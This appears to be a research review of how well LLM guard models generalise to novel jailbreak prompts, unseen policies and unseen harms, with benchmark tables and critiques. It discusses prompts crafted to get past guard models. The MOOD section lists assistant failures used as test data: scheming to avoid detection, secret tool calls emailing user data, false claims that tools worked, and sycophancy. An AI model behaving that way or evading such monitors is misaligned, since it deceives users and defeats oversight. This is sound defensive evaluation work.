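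Several things could explain the large falls that remain after allowing for the mix. The simplest explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Young wrote them to get past guard models, and acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack that he expected to work. The public prompts also varied widely in difficulty. Across all the models, the error rate was 9% to 28% in the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, but 57% on a public collection of real jailbreaks. It was 77% to 97% on the five groups of new prompts that Young lists. Given how much difficulty varied even among public prompts, the gap between public and new prompts may be due to difficulty rather than novelty.

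Young's software counted a response as wrong if it could not find the right verdict in it, so some errors were not misjudgements. NVIDIA's Nemotron model answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. This probably did not cause the fall, because such failures seem to have been about as common on public prompts. The error rate exceeded the rate at which models passed harmful prompts as safe by 11 points on the public jailbreaks and by 9.5 points in the hardest group of new prompts.

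Young also tested five of the models with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across the templates but fell by 57 points on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B's varied by 1.2 points but fell by 38. These results count against Young's suggestion that stable results across templates may be a sign of good generalisation.

### Disputable labels

Some of the new prompts may also have the wrong label. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice, and a plea for a refund after the return period, which would break a shop's policy but few safety policies. The models passed 88% and 82% of the prompts in these two groups, and Young counted these as harmful prompts that the models missed. His annotators agreed closely with one another, but the models were never given the annotators'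 rule and may have learned a different one.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used collection, and agreed with only 72.5% of the original labels. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts.

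*CourtGuard* (2026) used a stricter test, changing a label only if three people all agreed that it was wrong. It still changed 14.67% of labels in the BeaverTails dataset and 14.44% in ToxicChat. Its auditors examined only items where the paper's own system had disagreed with the benchmark's label, so the corrections were bound to favour that system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined 1,420 of its guard model's benchmark errors and likewise attributed a substantial fraction to disagreements over labels, a conclusion that also favours the paper's own model.

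If 14% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a classifier with perfect judgement scores 86%. A guard model can score higher only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. It might learn to do so from training data with the same origin, and what it learned would be useless or harmful on data labelled by other people. A model with a very high benchmark score could therefore score much lower on other data.

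A guard model's benchmark score can depend as much on the labelling rule as on the model. Most of the items Harsh and colleagues used came with an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they counted an item as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. When they raised this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, keeping the model and texts the same, the share of items labelled unsafe fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

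### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its test items appear in a model's training data. Young suspects that contamination raised the public scores, although he notes that his results cannot prove it. Outsiders usually cannot check, because developers seldom release their full training data. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own guard models on data they could search.

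*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guard model's 464,092 rows of training data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a dataset that also repeats some prompts across its own splits. Removing the 199 exact matches from the test moved the model's F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The most aggressive filter, which also removed partial matches, lowered it to 0.809. On the other rescored benchmarks, F1 changed by at most 0.017. Contamination of this kind was common but had little effect on the scores, though it could matter more for another model, particularly one trained for longer on the same items.

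A classifier's score on a test set seems to depend much more on whether it trained on data from the same source than on whether it saw the test items themselves. Fomin, whose classifiers read the frozen features of language models, tested them on the official test prompts of six datasets. He then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifiers on it. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The two tests used somewhat different samples from each dataset, but that probably doesn't explain the larger drops.

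The loss also varied with the language model. ROC-AUC fell by 8.0 points for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and by 16.5 for a Qwen model with 2 billion. Results on individual datasets were even less predictable. The classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B and the small Qwen model both had nearly perfect scores when Fomin tested them on familiar sources, but on one set of attacks on AI agents, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% and the Qwen classifier caught none.

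Young's experiment cannot separate the effects of contamination, familiarity with the source and prompt difficulty. He also did not run the base models on the same prompts, so his results show a generalisation gap but not whether fine-tuning eroded the models' judgement.

### Confidence on unfamiliar prompts

If a guard model were less confident about unfamiliar prompts, a system could limit the damage from them by sending doubtful cases to a person or a larger model. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether guard models' confidence can be trusted. They compared the probability a model gives its verdict with how often such verdicts are right. In a well-calibrated model, 90% of verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct.

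The researchers sorted verdicts into groups by confidence and measured the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For example, if a model is 95% confident about every prompt but right about only 70% of them, the error is 25%.

WildGuard had the lowest average error for classifying prompts, 14.4%, among nine guard models tested on twelve benchmarks. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned over 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, far more than their accuracy justified. The error also varied between benchmarks, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8%. A confidence cut-off that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another.

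Prompt verdicts were also poorly calibrated when the researchers used jailbreak prompts, which differ greatly from ordinary ones. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of the error came from underconfidence. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 35 points must therefore come from correct verdicts that the model gave with too little confidence.

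Simple corrections helped only a little. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, without changing any verdict. Fitted on one small benchmark, it lowered Llama Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method, which estimates a model's bias from its response to a blank prompt, improved most of the models but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1%.

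One cause of the poor calibration was that Llama Guard 3 evidently classified the chatbot's answer partly by the user's prompt. When the researchers replaced the answer with a blank space, the model gave an average probability of 63% that the answer was safe if the prompt was harmless, but only 16% if the prompt was harmful. This shortcut works on any benchmark where harmful prompts usually get harmful answers, but fails when a chatbot refuses a harmful request. The researchers did not test the base models, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning created the shortcut or made the models' confidence less reliable.

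### How to measure erosion

In a good test of erosion, the guard model and its base model judge the same items under the same written policy. The base model's instructions also need care, because its results can depend heavily on their wording. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect instructions hidden in other texts, it caught between 11% and 93% of them, depending on which of four wordings was used. Its false positive rate also rose, from 1.4% to 18.9%. An experimenter who picked a bad wording could therefore make fine-tuning look better than it is. One remedy is to choose the wording on separate data before the test. Reading the model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" directly also prevents unreadable answers from being counted as errors.

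Because recall and false alarms rise together, the two versions must also be compared at the same false positive rate. For example, Harsh and colleagues ranked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard first of 14 models, with a recall of 84%, counting its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 46% of the safe items. With those verdicts counted as safe, its recall was 47%, its false positive rate was about 7%, and it would have ranked tenth. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which ranked second to last, had a recall of 25%, also with a false positive rate of about 7%. At equal false positive rates, the difference in recall between the two models was 22 points instead of 59.

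The experimenter can fix the false positive rate in two ways. The first is to set each version's threshold on the unfamiliar safe items, so that each flags, say, 5% of them. Any difference in recall then shows how well each version ranks unfamiliar harmful items above safe ones. The second is to set the thresholds on familiar safe items and keep them for the unfamiliar test. This shows what a user would experience, but a fall in recall may then come only from a misplaced threshold. Reporting both results would separate threshold errors from poorer ranking.

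Experimenters who report accuracy, precision or F1 should also keep the share of unsafe items the same in the familiar and unfamiliar sets. The choice of safe items matters whichever measure is used. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, all the safe items and most of the unsafe ones came from one source, while three other collections supplied only unsafe items. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising the source. Young's new prompts included only ten safe ones, too few to estimate false alarms. A model that flagged none of the ten could still have an underlying false positive rate of 25%.

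Finally, the test needs enough items. Suppose fine-tuning lowers recall on unfamiliar data from 81% to 75%, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If the two versions judge separate samples, the number of unsafe items that each version needs is approximately

n = 7.84 × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.06² ≈ 740.

The number 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a fall of three points takes roughly four times as many items as detecting a fall of six. Young's 135 harmful new prompts were more than enough to detect a fall of 50 points, but far too few to detect a fall of six.

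Testing both versions on the same items usually reduces the number needed. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare models, uses only the items on which the versions disagree, because the others don't show a difference between them. Suppose 10% of the unsafe items are caught only by the base model and another 4% only by the fine-tuned version. Recall still falls by six points, but about 300 unsafe items are now enough. Measuring the false positive rate requires a separate sample of safe items. A measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about four points with 100 safe items and just over one point with 1,000.

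## Do guard models apply new policies worse than the models they were built from?

Some guard models do apply new policies worse than the models they were built from, but the evidence is weaker than the best-known results suggest. Under a policy written for financial services, four of five released guard models scored lower than a general model of the same family. When the same researchers fine-tuned two small models on one fixed policy, one scored lower under the financial policy than it had before fine-tuning. Other experiments found no loss, and several guard models trained on many policies beat their base models under policies that were not in their training data. The clearest damage from training on a single policy is that a model may keep giving the answers it learned even when the rules in its prompt have changed.

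### Five guard models under a financial policy

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Bloomberg, paired five guard models with general models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. They used the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, as the seen policy and tested the models on it with Aegis 2.0. The label "seen" is approximate, since IBM trained Granite Guardian on its own list of risks. The unseen policy came with FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts in eight categories, including confidential disclosure, financial misconduct and impartiality in financial services.

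The researchers put the new definitions in the part of each guard's prompt that normally holds its policy. They gave the general models the same definitions in an ordinary instruction.

| Model | Type | Seen policy: F1 | Financial policy: precision | Financial policy: recall | Financial policy: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Guard | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | General | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
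| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | General | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Guard | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | General | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Guard | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
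| Granite-8B-Instruct | General | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Four of the guard models scored 0.12 to 0.19 lower when the policy changed, and Granite Guardian scored 0.02 lower. All the general models except the smallest scored about the same under both policies.

The paper's text and tables disagree on some figures. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B scores 0.62 under the financial policy in the text but 0.65 in the table, which fits its precision and recall. The text also describes the general models as consistently better, but Llama Guard 3 1B beat its general counterpart by 0.58 to 0.54. That general model had little judgement for fine-tuning to erode, because it flagged nearly everything. It caught 98% of the unsafe prompts, but 62% of its flags were wrong.

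The Llama pairs also don't compare the same model before and after guard training. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from pretrained Llama models that had not been instruction-tuned, but Liu and colleagues compared it with the Instruct versions. The gap between 0.65 and 0.81 may therefore reflect instruction tuning the guard never had, rather than ability it lost in fine-tuning. The other three guards did start from the instruction-tuned models in the table, and they scored 0.16, 0.10 and 0.03 lower than those models.

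The ranking changed on a harder task, in which the models had to name the category that each unsafe financial prompt violated. The guards won four of the five pairs, with ShieldGemma-2B reaching an F1 of 0.44 against 0.19 for Gemma-2-2B. In the fifth pair, Granite Guardian scored 0.25 against 0.43 for its general counterpart because it named far too many categories. But on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 questions that mixes familiar and new categories, the general models did better at naming the category in all five pairs. The guards' disadvantage under new policies therefore depends on both the task and the policy.

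### Poorer judgement, or fewer flags?

Most of the guards flagged fewer prompts than their general counterparts, even under the seen policy. A misplaced threshold alone could explain this. Precision and recall give some indication of whether it does, because both models in a pair judged the same prompts.

ShieldGemma-9B had lower precision and lower recall than Gemma-2-9B under the financial policy. A stricter threshold normally raises one and lowers the other, so it cannot easily explain a loss of both. The models also received the policy differently. Gemma saw the whole list of categories at once, while ShieldGemma judged the eight categories one at a time and flagged the prompt if any answer was "yes". This difference should have raised ShieldGemma's recall, so it doesn't explain the lower recall either. Of the five pairs, this one is the best evidence that safety training damaged a model's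 judgement.

Under the unseen policy, Llama Guard 3 8B's results are almost exactly what you would get by cancelling a third of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's flags at random, which would leave precision at 0.79 and lower recall from 0.83 to 0.55. A stricter threshold on a model that ranks prompts well would raise precision, because it would cancel the most doubtful flags first. That is what happened under the seen policy, where the guard had lower recall than the Instruct model (0.66 against 0.90) but higher precision (0.93 against 0.77).

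The other two pairs are less informative. ShieldGemma-2B and Granite Guardian both had slightly higher precision and lower recall than their base models, which a stricter threshold would also produce.

Results for individual categories also suggest that unfamiliar rules were only part of the problem. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 47% of the prompts that broke the rule on defamation, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed almost none, even though defamation is on the MLCommons list that Meta used to train the guard. The difference was smaller for impartiality in financial services, which is much further from the usual safety categories. There the guard missed 63% and the general model 39%. Overall, the guard's recall was 28 points lower than the general model's under the financial policy and 24 points lower under the seen policy.

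Liu and colleagues did not report ROC-AUC or compare the models at equal false positive rates. Either would have distinguished the two explanations more clearly.

### Two models before and after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on the 24,096 training prompts of Aegis 2.0, always with the same list of 12 categories. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning. The table also includes results for their remedy, augmented policy training. "Category F1" measures how well the model named the violated category.

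| Model and training | Seen policy: F1 | Financial policy: precision | Financial policy: recall | Financial policy: F1 | Financial policy: category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, untuned | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
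| Gemma-2-2B, plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Plain fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 from 0.82 to 0.87 under the policy seen in training and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.75 under the financial policy. The drop is erosion as measured by F1, but recall fell by 11 points while precision rose by 4, so a stricter threshold for flagging violations could account for the whole change. The guard would still miss more violations until someone reset the threshold.

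Llama's score improved under both policies, from 0.72 to 0.87 under one and from 0.54 to 0.71 under the other. The untuned model had flagged nearly everything, and fine-tuning taught it to let safe prompts through.

The models also got much worse at naming the category of harm, which is harder to attribute to a threshold. Category F1 fell from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama and from 0.19 to 0.01 for Gemma. The models answer with a code, such as S3, that refers to a numbered list in the prompt, and each policy numbers its categories differently. Results on Do-Not-Answer suggest that the tuned Llama had memorised the Aegis 2.0 codes instead of using the list in the prompt. S3 means criminal planning in Aegis 2.0 and illegal activity in Do-Not-Answer, and no other code has a similar meaning in both lists. The tuned model had an F1 of 0.76 on illegal activity and at most 0.04 on each of the other eleven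 categories. It scored zero on stereotypes and bias, although hate had been one of its training categories.

When the policy stays fixed during training, a model can memorise the category codes because it never needs to read the list to answer correctly. It may still recognise the harm. On AILuminate, a set of 1,204 unsafe prompts in familiar categories with different numbering, plain fine-tuning cut Gemma's category F1 from 0.29 to 0.13 but slightly raised the share of prompts it flagged, from 81% to 83%. Gemma became worse at using a new list, which matters whenever a developer needs the verdict to name the broken rule.

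Liu and colleagues also trained another copy of Llama on the same data with every example duplicated, which doubled the amount of training. Under the financial policy, its recall was 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the first copy, and its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.71. This fits the claim that longer training on one policy does more damage, but a difference of 0.04 between two training runs is weak evidence.

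### How augmented policy training works

If a model ignores the policy because the policy never changes during training, an obvious remedy is to change it. Augmented policy training keeps the user's prompts as they are and alters the rules around them:

1. **Deleting categories.** For 16,344 training prompts, the researchers removed between one and five categories at random and renumbered the rest. An unsafe prompt always kept at least one category that it violated, so its verdict stayed the same, but the code for that category often changed.
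2. **Editing the rules.** For 7,752 safe prompts, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the policy so that the prompt became unsafe. In 2,964 cases it tightened an existing category, and in 4,788 it wrote a new one. For example, the question of whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal is safe under Aegis 2.0 but breaks a new rule on the ethical treatment of animals.
3. **Combining the data.** The researchers added the altered copies to the 24,096 originals and fine-tuned the model on all 48,192 examples. The same prompt could now appear as safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

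They tested the parts separately on Llama under the financial policy.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 only | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Aegis 2.0, duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| With categories reordered | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With categories deleted | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With rules edited | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
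| With all three changes | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Editing alone made the model flag every unsafe prompt, but half its flags were wrong. The edits only changed labels from safe to unsafe, so the model could learn that an altered policy means "unsafe". Deletion added examples where the policy was altered but safe prompts stayed safe, which probably explains why combining the two worked so much better than editing alone.

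On Gemma, the method brought F1 back to 0.80, close to the untuned model's 0.81, but with lower precision (0.80 instead of 0.93) and higher recall (0.81 instead of 0.72). On Do-Not-Answer, recall fell from 74% for the untuned model to 64% after plain fine-tuning and 57% with the method. The gain in naming categories was more consistent. Under the financial policy, both models finished well above their untuned versions but below Llama Guard 3 8B, which scored 0.53.

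Liu and colleagues emphasise that their tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama matched or beat much larger guards. That holds for yes-or-no verdicts under the financial policy, but they had used 800 other FinancialRisk prompts as development data, so their choices may have favoured the policy they called unseen. They used no development data from MedSafetyBench, a set of medical prompts, or AIR-Bench, a set based on regulations and company policies. The small model's category F1 was 0.14 on MedSafetyBench and 0.23 on AIR-Bench, while Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.30 and 0.54. The small model flagged 99% of the medical prompts, but all of them were unsafe and the untuned model had already flagged 95%.

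### Rules that have little to do with harm

A company may want its chatbot to avoid promising refunds or discussing religion, rules that no standard list of harms covers. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test of guard models on such rules. Its 543 test conversations come with up to 91 rules each, and none of the rules appear in the training data.

Qwen3-4B, a general model from Alibaba, showed no erosion after training on ordinary safety data alone. Its F1 rose from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard's safety test and from 26.7 to 33.3 on DynaBench. The DynaBench gain means little, because 267 of DynaBench's 543 conversations contain a violation, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 66. Qwen3-4B flagged too rarely at the start for fine-tuning to lower its score much. Training on DynaBench's own examples instead raised its F1 to 75.4 on DynaBench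 and 68.0 on WildGuard, although those examples contained no standard safety categories.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on Qwen3Guard. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 5 of the 267 violations and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 6. The general model Qwen3-4B did somewhat better in a separate experiment in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), where its accuracy of 56.9% and F1 of 23.0% imply that it caught 35. Erosion could explain the difference, but the two teams used different prompts, and Qwen3Guard must answer using its own fixed categories, none of which covers a rule about refunds.

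More training could make up for whatever Qwen3Guard had lost. Feng and colleagues started from its weights and trained on 10,939 further examples, mostly records of AI agents at work. In some examples, they kept the record and changed the policy so that the correct verdict changed too. In others, they kept the policy and changed the record. The resulting 8-billion-parameter guard caught 75% of the violations in DynaBench with a precision of 77%.

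How far such training carries over seems to depend on how similar the new policies are. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a guard that checks whether AI agents follow rules while using websites. When its developers left one of five kinds of website out of training, the guard's accuracy on that kind averaged 90.8%, two to three points below its accuracy on the familiar kinds. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding examples with written policies to the training of a 600-million-parameter guard raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with the same family of policies, but gave only minor gains on DynaBench.

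### Do guard models read the policy?

A guard can score well on a policy test without using the particular rules it receives, for example by flagging whatever usually gets flagged. Li and colleagues tested for this by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, the guard from Hoover and colleagues, changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

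Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had eroded the guard's ability to reason about policies. But Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard-8B from Qwen3-8B, not Qwen3-4B, and Li and colleagues did not test Qwen3-8B. The measure may also favour models that rarely flag anything. If it counts every example that ends with a "safe" verdict, a model that labelled everything safe would score 100%. Qwen3-4B labels most violations safe even when the broken rule is present.

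When the researchers deleted all the rules, DynaGuard-8B's F1 fell from 56.6% to below 6%. The guard evidently responds to the presence of a policy, but often not to the removal of the one rule that matters.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed only the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. DynaGuard's accuracy fell more but remained slightly higher. It also gave the same verdict under different orderings in 87% of cases, compared with 80% for Qwen3-4B.

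The same paper contains a fairer comparison, between DynaGuard-4B and its own base model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | DynaGuard-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 23.0 | 69.9 |
| DynaBench with altered policies | 26.9 | 53.2 |
| GuardSet-X | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 53.5 | 77.0 |

Li and colleagues made the altered version of DynaBench by shuffling half of the rule lists and deleting the broken rules from 30% of the examples with violations. DynaGuard-4B lost 17 points on this version, so it earned part of its original score without applying the exact rules. It still had twice the F1 of its base model. Its accuracy was lower, 59.5% against 63.1%, but answering "safe" every time would score about 66%, so accuracy here mainly reflects how rarely a model flags anything. The guard also beat its base model on the two remaining tests, which come from other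 sources. It therefore applies new policies better than its base model does, although it tends to enforce rules that have been removed.

Researchers had earlier found a similar rigidity in judge models, which developers fine-tune to grade other models' answers. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked a judge called Auto-J to look for factual errors in answers to questions. It was right 59.6% of the time with its usual instructions and 58.3% with instructions written for that task, so the new instructions didn't help. The researchers described such judges as task-specific classifiers, and supported this by showing that DeBERTa, a much smaller model, came within about a point of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge on one of the judges' own test sets. They compared the judges with GPT-4 rather than with their base models, so the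 study parallels the guard results but doesn't test whether fine-tuning eroded the judges' judgement.

### Image guards trained on one policy and tested on five

Image guards allow a more direct test, because the same picture can be judged under several policies. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote five policies for a test called SafeEditBench. L1 allows every image in the set, while under L5, which forbids even kissing, 59% are unsafe. Each unsafe picture is paired with a copy in which an image editor changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

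The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They did this once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the rest, both as percentages.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
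| Supervised, L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Supervised training on L1 destroyed the model's judgement under every other policy. This is an extreme case, because the correct answer under L1 is always "safe" and the model learned to always give that answer. Supervised training on L4 is more like ordinary practice. It improved the model's score by 3 points on L4 and 4 on L3, but lowered it by 6 on L2 and 12 on L5.

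In Piao and colleagues' table, training on L5 lowers scores by 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2, and raises them slightly on L3 and L4, although they describe the L1 and L2 losses as severe. The L1 scores are consistent with a test set of 118 images, so the 7-point drop would amount to eight images.

Reinforcement learning mostly did less harm than supervised learning, but it also improved the model less on the policy it was trained on. After training on L5, the L5 score rose by 14 points with supervised learning and by 2.5 with reinforcement learning. After training on L4, however, reinforcement learning raised the L4 score slightly more and avoided the loss on L5.

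The loss was larger for QwenGuard-7B, a released image guard. It averaged 32.8% over the five policies, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model that Piao and colleagues compared it with, averaged 48.7%. The guard had also become worse at following instructions of any kind. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it scored 12% against the general model's 55%. When the researchers asked it to count the oncoming cars in a picture and reply with one letter, it produced a safety report. A model that answers every request with a safety report is unlikely to apply an unfamiliar policy well.

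### The same image under different rules

PolicyShiftBench, a larger test, gives less support to the idea that safety training caused this weakness. It was introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each, for 2,000 test cases. Nearly every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. The main measure, the policy shift score, takes pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair only if the model gets both right. A model that always gives an image the same verdict scores zero, and guessing at random would score about 25%.

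Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.8% and QwenGuard-7B scored 9.6%. Both scored far below random guessing, so both usually gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. If the general model could hardly adapt its verdicts to the policy, the guard cannot have lost much of that ability. Larger general models did better, with 27.4% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 50.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

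Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages and raised its score to 72.1%. In the first stage, they randomised the order and labels of the rules so that the model could not memorise positions or codes. In the second, they used matched pairs in which one policy forbids an image and another allows it. The training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the forbidding policy by at least a set margin m:

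penalty = max(0, m − [score under the forbidding policy − score under the allowing policy])

The penalty is zero once the difference reaches m. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score and always gets the full penalty, so judging the image alone no longer works.

The gains extended to policies that the researchers had kept out of training, where F1 rose from 12.1% to 67.0% and the policy shift score rose from 0 to 70.4%. On SafeEditBench, the tuned model scored 61.7%, compared with 48.7% for its base model. Fine-tuning a model as a guard can therefore make it better at applying new policies, at least when the correct verdicts in its training examples depend on the policy.

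Randomising the rules in the first stage raised average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9%, but lowered the policy shift score on unseen policies by 9.7 points. When Song and colleagues then ran the second stage on the matched pairs without the penalty, average F1 fell to 59.2%. With the penalty, it rose to 76.9%.

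## Do guard models recognise kinds of harm that their training left out?

Guard models recognise some kinds of harm that their training left out, mostly those that resemble harms it included. In the most direct test, a guard caught 83% of answers that tried to control the user, but almost none of the insecure code or the lies about failed software calls. These misses are mostly not evidence that fine-tuning eroded the guard's judgement, because a related model with no safety training caught fewer of the unseen harms overall.

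### The MOOD benchmark

Outsiders seldom know what data a released guard model was trained on, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guards for their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), on data that excludes seven known failures. This also keeps the benchmark from becoming outdated as quickly as one built on new harms, since developers would soon train their next guards on those harms.

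They took user messages from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model answered the messages with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each answer was. They used these scores to label each conversation safe or unsafe, then fine-tuned pretrained models with LoRA to predict the label.

The models' pretraining data surely included text about insecure code and flattery. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard learns from its later training which behaviour counts as unsafe.

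| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into damaging behaviour | 1,499 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Scheming | Plans in its written reasoning to cause harm and avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a cipher, role play or similar trick | 583 |
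| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Missing tools | Says that a failed software call worked, or pretends to have a tool | 1,458 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |

In the controlling, sycophancy and scheming sets, the user messages come from the same source as the training data and only the answers are unusual. In the other four, the prompts are unusual too.

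The table shows the recall, in per cent, of models built from Google's Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters). Each method's threshold is set to allow false alarms on 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. The "general model" had no safety training, and the last two columns show results for the guard combined with detectors of unfamiliar text.

| Test set | Guard | General model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
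|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 13.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 20.2 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 33.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 10.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8 | 18.2 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
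| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3 | 13.6 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The paper gives the guard's average recall as 38.8%, but that figure includes the familiar harms. The average over the seven held-out failures alone is 31.3%.

Even this average may be too high, because the guard may have seen some controlling answers in training. The search of the training data for excluded behaviours found controlling answers in 7.8% of conversations and no other failure in more than 2.9%, although most of these matches were probably mistakes. Without the controlling set, the guard's average falls to 22.8%.

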